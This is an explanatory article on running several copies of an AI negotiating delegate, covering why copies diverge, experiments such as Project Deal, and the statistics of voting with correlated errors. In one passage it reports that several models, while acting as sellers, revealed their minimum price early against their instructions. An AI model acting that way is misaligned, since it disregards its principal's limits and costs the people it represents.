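# Running parallel copies of an AI delegate: voting, cross-checking and simultaneous negotiation

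## Copies of one delegate: what they share and how far their deals differ

An AI delegate is a program built on a large language model that negotiates or buys for a person or a firm. It reads the other side's messages, writes replies and closes deals within limits its user sets beforehand. A user who wants a second opinion or a second negotiation can start several sessions of the same delegate at once, which nobody can do with a human agent. How much the extra sessions add depends on how much they differ.

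The *principal* is the person or firm the delegate serves. The *counterparty* is the person, firm or agent on the other side. A *copy* (or instance) is one running session of the delegate. All copies have the same *weights*, the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds. But each copy has its own conversation and receives nothing from the others' unless the principal's software passes it on. A counterparty's agent that runs on the same model does not count as a copy here, because it works for somebody else.

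A packaging firm, for example, wants to buy a used labelling machine, and a dealer asks $48,000 for it. The firm authorises its delegate to pay at most $42,000, which is the delegate's *price cap*. The firm does not know the dealer's *reservation price*, the lowest price the dealer would accept.

The firm could use copies in three ways. First, they could vote. When the dealer makes a final offer of $41,500 with a six-month warranty, five copies read it separately, each answers accept or decline, and the firm follows the majority. Second, copies could check one another's reading of the terms. If four copies report that the dealer pays for installation and one reports that the buyer does, somebody should look at the clause. Third, copies could negotiate simultaneously, one with each of six dealers. Each conversation is then a separate *negotiation thread*.

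### Ten people and ten copies

The firm could instead hire ten human brokers. Their careers would differ, so a broker who once repaired labelling machines would notice things that a former lawyer would miss. They would also have their own interests. All ten would expect to be paid, and a broker on commission would earn nothing by walking away from a bad deal.

Much of the economics of organisations concerns the cost of getting people to act in the interests of whoever hired them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that most people dislike work and may shirk, whereas developers can in principle design an artificial agent's objectives so that it has no reason to. That would save the firm much of the monitoring, and each extra copy needs only computing time, not a salary. But Hadfield and Koh also stress that nobody can be sure what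 a trained model is optimising. Copying makes this problem worse, because if a delegate has picked up a habit of closing deals too eagerly, all ten copies have it, whereas ten human brokers' differing motives would at least bias them in different ways.

Copies also share the same knowledge. If one copy misunderstands a shipping term, the error comes from its weights, and the other nine copies have the same weights. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents' errors to be more correlated than humans' because firms copy one agent many times, so its mistakes don't cancel out in the aggregate. They present this mechanism as plausible and cite as a precedent the part that automated trading probably played in the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, but they do not measure it for language models.

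### Why copies diverge at all

In practice, copies with the same weights and instructions still negotiate differently. The first cause is deliberate randomness in how a language model writes. It produces one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a copy has written "We could offer" and the model gives 55% to $38,000, 30% to $39,000 and 15% to $40,000 (treating each figure as a single token). Three copies may then open with three different bids.

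A setting called *temperature* controls how much the draws vary. If the model's raw score for token *i* is zᵢ, the software draws that token with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. At T = 0.5 the three bids above get about 73%, 22% and 5%. At T = 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the most likely token, so the firm would expect $38,000 every time.

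Even at temperature 0, commercial services return different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers store a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The company added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

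Thinking Machines attribute the variation to the number of customers using a server at once. The server handles many requests together as a batch, the size of the batch changes how the chip splits up its sums, and the split changes the rounding. The packaging firm's copies can therefore differ because other customers were using the same server. The rounding differences are minute and matter only where two tokens are almost tied, but a long answer contains many near-ties. Thinking Machines reject the common explanation that the parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, because the calculations in a language model's normal operation do not depend on which part finishes first.

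Thinking Machines tested the effect by sending 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a model with publicly available weights. According to *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), the test produced 80 different completions, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 completions matched exactly. Even before the fix, a one-line bid would probably have come out the same every time, but a page of reasoning about whether to bid might well have varied. Different wordings can express the same opinion, so a firm cannot take variety in the text as evidence of variety in judgement.

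Copies also diverge when they call outside tools such as search engines, stock lists and pricing models, which can return different results from one minute to the next. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes this happening at freight brokerages, which match cargo with trucking companies. Their pricing models revise the target rate during a negotiation. When fighting disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, diesel futures rose 14% in one day and brokerages had to revise their targets across hundreds of live negotiations. In the packaging firm's case, one copy might find a comparable machine listed at $39,000 in the morning, while another searching in the afternoon might not find it because it has sold. Such differences bring in new information about the world, unlike those caused by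 randomly drawing tokens.

Conversation then amplifies all of this. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, write a buyer's message at round t as a draw

m(t) ~ π( · | b, v, x, h(t−1)),

where π is the buyer's policy (here, the model), b its private limits and preferences, v the product, x the market context, and h(t−1) everything that the two sides have said so far. Two copies start with the same b, v and x and an empty history. As soon as one message differs, their histories differ, and every later message is a draw from a different distribution. The seller's replies depend on the history as well, so the counterparty widens the gap. One copy asks the dealer to take $38,000 and gets a counteroffer of $45,000. Another asks what the dealer's best price is and learns that the machine has been in the warehouse for eight months. Five messages later the first copy is haggling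 over price and the second is discussing a discount for quick collection.

Copies that vote on a finished offer all read the same text, whereas separate negotiations can branch in different directions. The voting copies should probably resemble each other more closely than the negotiating copies do.

### Random error and shared error

Some of these differences are mistakes, and it matters to the principal whether the other copies make the same ones. A *random error* is a mistake that some copies make and others do not. Suppose that a copy reading the dealer's contract overlooks the deposit clause about one time in ten, purely by chance. Most of a group of five copies will rarely overlook it together, so a majority vote will usually remove the error. A *shared error* is a mistake that most copies make on the same case. Suppose the contract is "ex works", which means that the buyer pays for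 transport from the seller's premises, but the model tends to read the phrase as including delivery. Then four or five of the five copies will report that delivery is free, and the firm will trust the majority's wrong answer more than it would have trusted the same answer from a single copy.

We can likewise think of the price a copy negotiates as the price a good negotiator would have reached, plus a bias shared by all copies in that situation, plus a deviation specific to that run. Averaging over many runs shrinks the deviation but not the bias. Hadfield and Koh rely on the same distinction when they argue that prices in a large market stay informative despite AI shoppers' mistakes, as long as those mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

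The firm cannot tell from agreement among the copies which kind of error it faces, since five matching answers might all be correct or all repeat the same misreading. To find out, a researcher has to run many copies on the same case and compare their answers with one known from another source. Few negotiation studies do this, because most repeat runs to get a steadier average.

### How far deals differ between runs

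The most realistic repeated negotiation on record is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their answers became the instructions for a personal delegate with $100 to spend. For a week, the delegates posted items, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without human intervention.

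Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In Runs A and D, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In Runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Run A was the real one. Its delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

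Runs A and D are close to an ideal test of copies because they used the same people, goods, instructions and model. However, Anthropic's main report concentrates on comparing Opus with Haiku and gives no figure for how far an item's price moved between these two all-Opus runs. Its totals do allow a rough minimum for how many items sold just once. The four runs produced 782 transactions, and 161 items sold at least twice. Even if all 161 had sold in every run, they would account for only 644 transactions. Assuming one listed item per transaction, at least 138 items must therefore have sold in only one run. Haiku's presence in two runs explains some of this, as does the size of the market, since one early purchase among 69 delegates changes what everyone else can buy. Even so, whether an item sold seems to have depended a good deal on the run.

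Project Deal's best-known price gap is between two models, so it isn't evidence about copies of one model. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. This gap may not be clean evidence about the models either, because some of it could be the luck of a single run. Across the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, and the bike's $27 gap is over seven times that.

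The model comparison shows that principals can miss a weakness in their delegate. Anthropic estimates that for the same item Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and of Haiku's at 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Someone who had run five copies of a Haiku delegate would have had five weak bargainers and, most likely, the same impression of fairness.

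Telling delegates to negotiate aggressively did not help much. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices those participants had named in their interviews. Omissions from the instructions could matter more. One participant's delegate bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The interviews had lasted under ten minutes, and Anthropic observe that they did not always elicit much detail. If nobody had told the delegate about the first snowboard, further copies with the same instructions would have lacked that information too.

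The numbers on how much results vary when a model simply repeats the same negotiations come from benchmarks. Liu and colleagues built AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated negotiations over shop goods, taxi rides, food deliveries and apartments, in which one model plays both buyer and seller. Its main score has a maximum of 100 and is higher for quick deals that create a lot of value and divide it evenly. They ran the full set three times per model with different random seeds, the starting numbers for the random draws. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 42.1, with a standard deviation of 0.9 between runs. GPT-5.4 averaged 35.4, with a standard deviation of 1.2. InternVL3-38B, a smaller model with public weights, averaged 23.1, with a standard deviation of 2.0.

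Each of those deviations is for an average over 160 negotiations, in which good and bad luck largely cancel. If luck in one negotiation is independent of luck in the next, the standard deviation for a single negotiation is √160, or about 12.6, times larger, which is roughly 11 points for Gemini and 25 for InternVL3. These estimates are rough because they come from only three runs. Still, the packaging firm is buying one machine, so Gemini's 11 points is a better guide to the firm's risk than its 0.9.

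Liu and colleagues also varied the temperature on a subset of 32 tasks. Gemini scored 42.4 at temperature 0, 42.6 at 0.7 and 41.9 at 1.0, and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct scored 24.2, 24.5 and 24.1. Temperature made no systematic difference to the average quality of the deals, though it may change how much individual deals vary, which these averages do not show. At every setting Gemini stayed almost 58 points below the maximum. Because this shortfall persists across seeds and temperatures, it comes from the model itself, and running more copies will not fix it. Much of it came from missed trade-offs. Across the five models tested, the agreed contracts left between about 33% and 43% of the available joint value unrealised. A delegate with this weakness would argue with the dealer about price without considering a later delivery date in return for a longer warranty.

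The freight study comes closer to the right design. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model (GPT-OSS 20B, at temperature 0.7) act as the broker against five scripted trucking companies, and ran every combination of load, trucking company and price change ten times. The broker reached agreement in 69.6% of the 2,250 runs. In those runs, it kept an average of 64% of the range between its lowest and highest permitted rates. However, the study pools the ten repetitions and does not report how much the results varied within each combination.

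Because of that omission, a principal with ten copies can't tell whether retrying a failed negotiation would help. Against the most stubborn of the scripted companies, the model closed 32.9% of 450 negotiations, which were ten runs of each of 45 cases. Every case may have closed in about three runs out of ten, in which case failure was a matter of luck and a broker that could try again would usually succeed eventually. Or 15 cases may have closed every time and the other 30 never, in which case trying again would have been pointless. The pooled rate would be about the same either way. The published margin of ±1.9 points on the overall agreement rate is what the standard formula gives for 2,250 independent runs. If copies tend to succeed and fail on the same loads, the true margin is wider.

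One of the model's faults seems to be shared across copies. On average, it lowered an earlier offer 2.64 times per negotiation, which truckers take as a sign of bad faith. The researchers had deliberately left any rule against this out of its instructions, and a fault that frequent is unlikely to be confined to a few runs. In their own method, a formula sets each offer and the language model only puts it into words, so copies with the same inputs always quote the same price. This removes random error in the price, but the fixed policy closed only 4.4% of negotiations against the stubborn company.

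Simulated house sales show most clearly how copies' deals can vary little around a shared bias. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had each of four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 negotiate with itself 100 times. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, so an even split would be $230,000. They compared the results with data from an earlier experiment in which people negotiated over the same house.

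| Negotiator | Median price | Width of the middle half of prices |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $1,000–1,700 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $1,700–1,800 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $1,800–1,900 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $1,400–1,700 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $1,900–2,000 |

*Sales negotiated in ordinary language. The widths are ranges because the paper lists buyers and sellers separately and their figures differ slightly.*

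With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, at least half the sales closed at the seller's minimum. If no seller went below it, three-quarters closed within about $2,000 of it. Prices varied little between runs compared with the $5,000 gap between the typical sale and the midpoint. More surprisingly, the prices people agreed on varied no more than the copies' prices. People differed from the models in where their prices centred and, to some extent, in tactics. Their most common approach, at 30%, was to listen and ask probing questions, which every model did less than 5% of the time.

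Part of the bias arose because several models, when playing the seller, often revealed their minimum price early, against instructions. The prompts may also have contributed. The buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print for a later experiment give $225,000 as the target price, and every copy gets the same instructions. That experiment varied the strength of the buyer's or seller's position in six combinations, and ran each with and without details about the house and its neighbourhood. GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six combinations without the details, and ranged from $230,000 to $233,800 with them. Adding the details for every copy moved the price several times further than copies usually differed from one another.

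These models are small and now old, and stronger ones may well hold out for more. But if the packaging firm sold its old machine through ten copies of any model with this habit, most would return with offers near the firm's minimum, and a manager comparing them could easily mistake that minimum for the market price.

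## How many votes correlated copies are worth

Ten copies that return similar offers may give a manager little more information than one copy would. How much more depends on how often the copies are wrong at the same time. The usual starting point for working this out is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem on when a majority decides better than one person. It covers questions with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes that voters are competent, meaning that each is right with a probability p above one half, and independent, meaning that one voter's error doesn't change the chance that another errs. Under these conditions, as an odd-sized group of equally competent voters grows, its majority becomes more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 (Karge 2026, *Bridging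 Dependence*).

For the packaging firm, the question is whether to accept the dealer's final offer. If n independent copies each answer correctly with probability p, the chance that exactly k of them do so is C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k copies out of n. The majority is right whenever k is more than half of n, so

P(majority right) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

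If three copies are each independently right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 51.2% and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five copies the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with nine, 98.0%. But if each copy is right less than half the time, adding copies makes the majority less accurate. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote is right 35.2% of the time with three copies and 26.7% with nine.

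Copies of one model strain the theorem's independence condition. People who build voting systems know this and often cite the theorem anyway. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), for example, uses it to justify a vote among three classifiers of speakers at council meetings, while noting that all three run on the same model.

Theorists have studied which theorems about voting still hold when votes aren't independent. Ladha (1992) limited the average correlation between votes, and Pivato later did something similar with average covariance. In Boland, Proschan and Tong's model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise relies on private judgment. Karge connects the two approaches by showing that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two votes is the square of the probability of following the leader. A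 correlation of 0.3 therefore corresponds to voters who follow the leader about 55% of the time.

### The effective number of votes

The cost of correlation follows from a short calculation. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the copies' judgments. Each might be a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one, or it might be an estimate of a price. Suppose that every judgment has variance σ² and that any two have correlation ρ, so that their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

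Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Extra copies shrink the second term towards zero, but the first term, ρσ², stays whatever n is.

The average of m independent judgments has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for m gives the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as that of the n correlated ones:

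effective number of votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0 this equals n, and at ρ = 1 it equals 1 no matter how many copies vote. In between, it rises with n but never exceeds 1/ρ. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives the example of eight attempts at ρ = 0.3, which are worth 8/3.1, or 2.6 votes. A hundred would be worth 3.3, which is almost the limit. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that even at ρ = 0.1, a committee of a thousand concentrates no better than about ten independent voters.

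The effective number of votes measures variance, but a principal cares about the chance that the majority is right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) converts one into the other by treating the number of correct votes as if it followed a bell curve. For copies that are right 80% of the time, the paper's formula gives a majority of eight about an 89% chance of being right when ρ = 0.3. Eight independent votes, with ties broken by a coin toss, would have a 97% chance. The exact model below shows that even 89% is too high.

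### Averaging price estimates

The variance formula applies most directly to prices. Suppose the packaging firm asks several copies what its old labelling machine would sell for. Suppose also that the error all copies share varies across machines with a standard deviation of $2,000, and that each copy's own error has a standard deviation of $3,000. The shared error then accounts for 4/13 of the variance, so ρ is 0.31.

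One copy's typical error is √(2,000² + 3,000²), or about $3,600. Averaging nine copies divides only the 3,000² term by nine, which lowers the typical error to about $2,240. Averaging a hundred copies lowers it only to about $2,020, because averaging doesn't reduce the $2,000 error that all the copies share.

If the model has the same bias on every machine, the bias is harder to notice because it does not affect ρ, which measures whether errors rise and fall together around their average. If the model also overvalued every machine by $1,500, ρ would stay at 0.31 and all the averages would be $1,500 too high. The firm could find this bias only by comparing estimates with actual sale prices, and could then subtract it.

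Repeated numerical judgments vary enough to make averaging worthwhile. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models scored answers to 29 questions in 50 trials. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, and averaging nine scores would cut that to 0.20. This variation made up 44.7% of the total variance, and differences between questions the other 55.3%. The paper attributes the 55.3% to real differences in answer quality, but an answer that the model consistently overrates also adds to that share. Measuring how much of it is shared error would require a set of correct scores.

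### Where the correlation comes from

Voting copies make correlated errors even though they do not see one another's answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna had 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer difficult multiple-choice questions separately. The correlation between one copy being right and another being right was 0.957, and it was 0.923 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Their paper nevertheless states that independent sampling has zero correlation by construction.

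The two statements are compatible because they concern different things. For a single offer, with a fixed prompt and fixed settings, the model has some probability q of judging the offer correctly, and each copy is a separate draw with that probability. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, observe that repeated samples like these are exactly independent. Someone who already knew q would learn nothing about the next copy from one copy's mistake.

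But the firm does not know q, which differs from one offer to the next. A plain offer at a low price might have q = 0.99, while one with a badly drafted warranty might have q = 0.3. If one copy misjudges an offer, that offer was probably one of the hard ones, so the other copies probably misjudged it too. The copies' errors are therefore correlated across offers because q varies.

This can be made exact. Two copies are both right on a given case with probability q². Averaged over all cases, that is E[q²], while two independent votes with the same overall accuracy p would both be right with probability p². The difference, E[q²] − p², is the variance of q. Dividing by the variance of a single vote, p(1 − p), gives

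ρ = Var(q)/[p(1 − p)].

If every case were equally hard, q would not vary and ρ would be 0. If the model always judged some cases correctly and always misjudged the rest, q would be either 1 or 0 and ρ would be 1.

Adding copies makes the vote more likely to return the answer that the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right. On a case with q = 0.65, about 65% of a thousand copies will answer correctly, and the majority will be right almost every time. On a case with q = 0.45, the majority will usually be wrong, and adding copies will make it wrong more often. *Odds Law* proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases on which q is below one half. If q never fell below one half, correlation would only slow the vote's progress towards perfect accuracy.

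### The beta-binomial model

To calculate how accurate a majority is, we have to assume how q is distributed across cases. A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. In the resulting *beta-binomial model*, q is drawn for each case from a beta distribution, and the copies then vote independently, each with probability q of being correct. The distribution's two parameters are a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ, so average accuracy p and correlation ρ determine it completely.

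With three copies the answer has a closed form. On a case with accuracy q, at least two of three copies are right with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³, which simplifies to 3q² − 2q³. The majority's overall accuracy M is the average of this over all cases, 3E[q²] − 2E[q³]. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, a study of stock-trading signals, substitutes the beta distribution's averages and obtains

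M = p[p + ρ(1 − p)][3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)]/(1 + ρ).

Zhang also proves that the majority's accuracy M falls steadily as the correlation ρ rises, whenever each copy's accuracy p is between one half and 1. If each copy is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time at ρ = 0, which matches Condorcet's formula. This drops to 83.6% at ρ = 0.3 and 81.6% at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1 it is 80%, no better than a single copy.

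Adding copies recovers only part of the accuracy lost to correlation. At ρ = 0.3, the beta distribution puts about 12% of cases below q = 0.5, so even an unlimited number of copies would be right only about 88% of the time. Three independent votes would do better. The bell-curve formula also gave a higher figure for eight copies, because it ignores how lopsided the distribution of votes is. At ρ = 0.5, the limit is about 83%.

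### A hundred decisions

As a simpler example, suppose the packaging firm has 100 offers to accept or decline in a year. A copy of its delegate decides correctly 98% of the time on 60 of them, and 65% of the time on another 25 that depend on a fine judgment about price. The remaining 15 contain something the model tends to misread, such as an "ex works" clause, and a copy gets these right only 20% of the time.

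| Decisions | One copy's accuracy | Right with one copy | Right with nine copies | Right with unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 98% | 58.8 | 60.0 | 60 |
| 25 | 65% | 16.3 | 20.7 | 25 |
| 15 | 20% | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All 100 | 78% | 78 | 81 | 85 |

*Expected number of correct decisions, using the majority formula within each row.*

Nine copies get 81 decisions right, three more than a single copy. Almost all the improvement comes from the 25 close calls, where voting adds between four and five correct decisions. The easy offers left little room for improvement. Voting makes the results worse on the 15 misread offers, where a single copy would have got three right by luck and nine copies get almost none right.

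If the firm had put the average accuracy of 78% into Condorcet's formula, it would have expected nine copies to get 97 decisions right. The formula is wrong here because it treats every decision as having average difficulty. For this mix of decisions, the correlation between copies (ρ) is 0.46, so nine copies are worth 1.9 independent votes, and adding more copies cannot raise that above 2.2.

The last four correct decisions also require many more copies. Going from one copy to nine adds three correct decisions, while going from nine to infinity adds four. A few dozen copies would achieve most of the possible gain on cases with q = 0.65, but close calls with q nearer to 0.5 would take hundreds or thousands. More votes would not fix the 15 misread offers, but a corrected instruction about "ex works" or a person who reads the clause could.

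### Estimating ρ from past decisions

A principal can measure the correlation from past decisions whose right answers are now known. Suppose the packaging firm takes 50 old offers, gives three copies the information available at the time, and compares their answers with the right ones. All three copies are right on 32 offers, two are right on 7, one is right on 5, and none is right on 6. That is 115 correct answers out of 150, or 77%.

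The quickest way to estimate the correlation between copies is to count how often pairs of them disagree. Three copies make three pairs per offer, or 150 pairs across 50 offers. On each of the 12 offers with a split vote, two of the three pairs disagree, which makes 24 disagreeing pairs, or 16%. Two independent copies, each with 77% accuracy, would disagree about 36% of the time (2 × 0.767 × 0.233). The correlation is roughly one minus the ratio of the observed rate to the independent rate, 1 − 16/36, or 0.55. At that correlation, nine copies of this delegate would be worth about 1.7 independent votes.

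Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a more careful version. With R copies per case, let fᵢ be the share that are right on case i. They compute

within = the average of fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) × R/(R − 1),

between = the variance of fᵢ across cases − within/R,

ρ = between/(between + within).

The "within" part is the chance variation on a given case, and the "between" part is the variation in difficulty across cases. The subtraction is needed because chance makes fᵢ vary a little even among equally hard cases. On the firm's data this method gives 0.56. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of test scores in the same way, into prediction variance and data variance.

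Such a trial doesn't need many copies. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. Two or three runs on half the problems predicted the correlation on the other half with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08, because the remaining error came from the choice of problems. The firm would therefore learn more from testing another 50 old offers than from running another three copies on the same ones.

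In the same study, treating all the runs as independent made the margin of error for new problems about half as wide as it should have been. The freight negotiations described earlier had ten runs per case. If those runs correlated as strongly as a typical model's runs in this study, the margin of error on the agreement rate would be about ±5 points, not the published ±1.9.

Calculating ρ from the votes on a single case always gives a wrong answer, because correlation exists only across cases. The formula compares the share of pairs that are both right with the square of the share of attempts that are right. When both shares come from the same problem, the result for N attempts is always −1/(N − 1), unless the votes are unanimous. Nitarach calculated ρ this way for attempts at olympiad-level mathematics problems, obtained 19 negative values, and concluded that the attempts had no correlation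 left to remove. All 19 values follow this rule: −0.5 for three attempts, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen. They depend only on the number of attempts, so they don't measure correlation.

With deals, unlike programming problems, the firm learns the outcome only if it made the purchase, so its file of known outcomes will contain few of the offers it declined. If copies tend to share the mistake of turning down good offers, the file will understate how often they make it together. The firm can fill part of the gap by checking what similar machines later sold for.

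A firm that doesn't know how its decisions turned out can still measure how often its copies agree. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing the observed rate of split votes with the rate expected if the copies were independent. Five independent copies with 80% accuracy would be unanimous on only about a third of decisions (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 33%). If the firm's five copies are unanimous on nine decisions out of ten, either they are far more accurate than 80% or their errors are correlated.

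Measured correlations between copies of one model are mostly well above the 0.3 of the running example. Zhou and colleagues found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 across the models they tested, with a median of 0.744. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. At the median correlation, five runs are worth 1.26 votes, and no number of runs is worth more than 1.34. These tests used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably make the runs vary more and lower the correlation somewhat.

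*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), a Google study, comes closer to an accept-or-decline vote because it used yes-or-no judgments and a temperature of 0.7. Seven open-weight models each judged ten times whether a response matched a reference answer. On a balanced set of 150 items, correlations between a model's repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so its ten judgments were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Using different models does not necessarily solve the problem, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine is worth about two independent votes.

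None of these measurements comes from deals, and ρ depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model. A firm whose offers are mostly close calls would find a lower ρ than one whose offers are either obvious or misleading. But a principal with no data of its own should expect a handful of copies to be worth fewer than two votes.

### Why the same correlation can give different majorities

The firm could not work out how accurate a majority is even if it knew ρ exactly, because ρ describes pairs of votes, and whether two out of three copies are right also depends on how often all three are right together. Sasahara and colleagues give an example in which correlation helps. Three advisers are all right 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and none is right 20% of the time. Each adviser is right 70% of the time and ρ is about 0.52, yet the majority is right 80% of the time,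 compared with 78.4% for independent advisers. The beta-binomial formula gives 71% for the same accuracy and correlation.

Copies cannot produce that exact pattern because it never has just one adviser right, and copies that sometimes split two to one for the right answer will also sometimes split two to one against it. At 70% individual accuracy, no mix of cases could raise the accuracy of a three-copy vote above 78.75%, barely more than the 78.4% that independent copies would reach. Once individual accuracy exceeds 75%, correlation always makes a three-copy vote less accurate.

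The outcome still varies a great deal when there are many copies. The table compares three ways a delegate's accuracy might vary across decisions, each with an average accuracy of 80% and a ρ of 0.3.

| How accuracy varies across decisions | Majority of three copies | Majority of unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution | 83.6% | 88% |
| 91% on four decisions out of five, 36% on the fifth | 84.1% | 80% |
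| 100% on 55 decisions in 100, 56% on the other 45 | 81.5% | 100% |

*Figures are exact up to rounding of the mixes.*

The middle row shows the opinion-leader model, in which each voter is right 91% of the time when the leader is right and 36% of the time when the leader is wrong. For copies, the "leader" is whichever answer the model favours on that case. Three copies do better than an unlimited number in this row because a small vote is still sometimes right by chance when the model favours the wrong answer. In the bottom row, every extra pair of copies helps because the model always favours the right answer, though sometimes only slightly.

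With three copies, the rows are less than three points apart, so a small trial of the vote would hardly distinguish them. To decide whether more copies are worthwhile, the firm should look at the individual decisions in its file. A larger vote probably wouldn't correct the six old offers that all three copies misjudged. It could get the 12 with split votes right or wrong, and running another 20 copies on just those would show which of them the model gets right more often than not.

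## Self-consistency: sampling one model several times and taking the commonest answer

The question of whether to accept an offer has two possible answers, but many of a delegate's other questions have more, such as what an offer costs in total or when a machine will arrive. The standard way to combine copies' answers to such questions is *self-consistency*, in which a program draws several samples from one model and returns the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022).

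### The algorithm

Suppose the dealer offers the packaging firm the labelling machine for $41,500, with 2% off for early payment, 6% tax on the discounted price and $900 for untaxed freight. The firm can use self-consistency to work out the total in four steps.

1. **Prompt.** The program asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt.
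2. **Sample.** The program sends the same prompt several times at a temperature above 0, so that the reasoning differs from one sample to the next. Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question.
3. **Extract.** A short piece of software called a parser discards the reasoning and keeps the final answer. For arithmetic, it takes the first number after the words "The answer is".
4. **Vote.** The program counts the extracted answers and returns the one with the most votes.

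Self-consistency returns the most common answer among the samples. This is the answer a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where aᵢ is the answer from sample i and 1(·) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The right total is $44,010.20. Suppose two of five copies find it, one forgets the discount and gets $44,890.00, one leaves out the freight and gets $43,110.20, and one taxes the freight and gets $44,064.20. The right total wins with two votes because each wrong total has only one. This is a *plurality* (the most votes), not a majority (more than half).

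Written reasoning lets the samples differ. On LaMDA-137B, an older model, self-consistency raised accuracy on school maths problems from 17.1% to 27.7% when the model reasoned in sentences, but only from 5.0% to 6.5% when it wrote only equations. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the equations being too short to vary much.

### Why it helps when wrong answers scatter

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, points out that a vote can succeed even when each sample is right only 30% of the time, provided that the wrong answers are diverse. Suppose the other 70% is split equally among seven wrong answers, so that each comes up 10% of the time. If ties are broken at random, the most common answer is right 43% of the time with five copies and about 93% of the time with forty.

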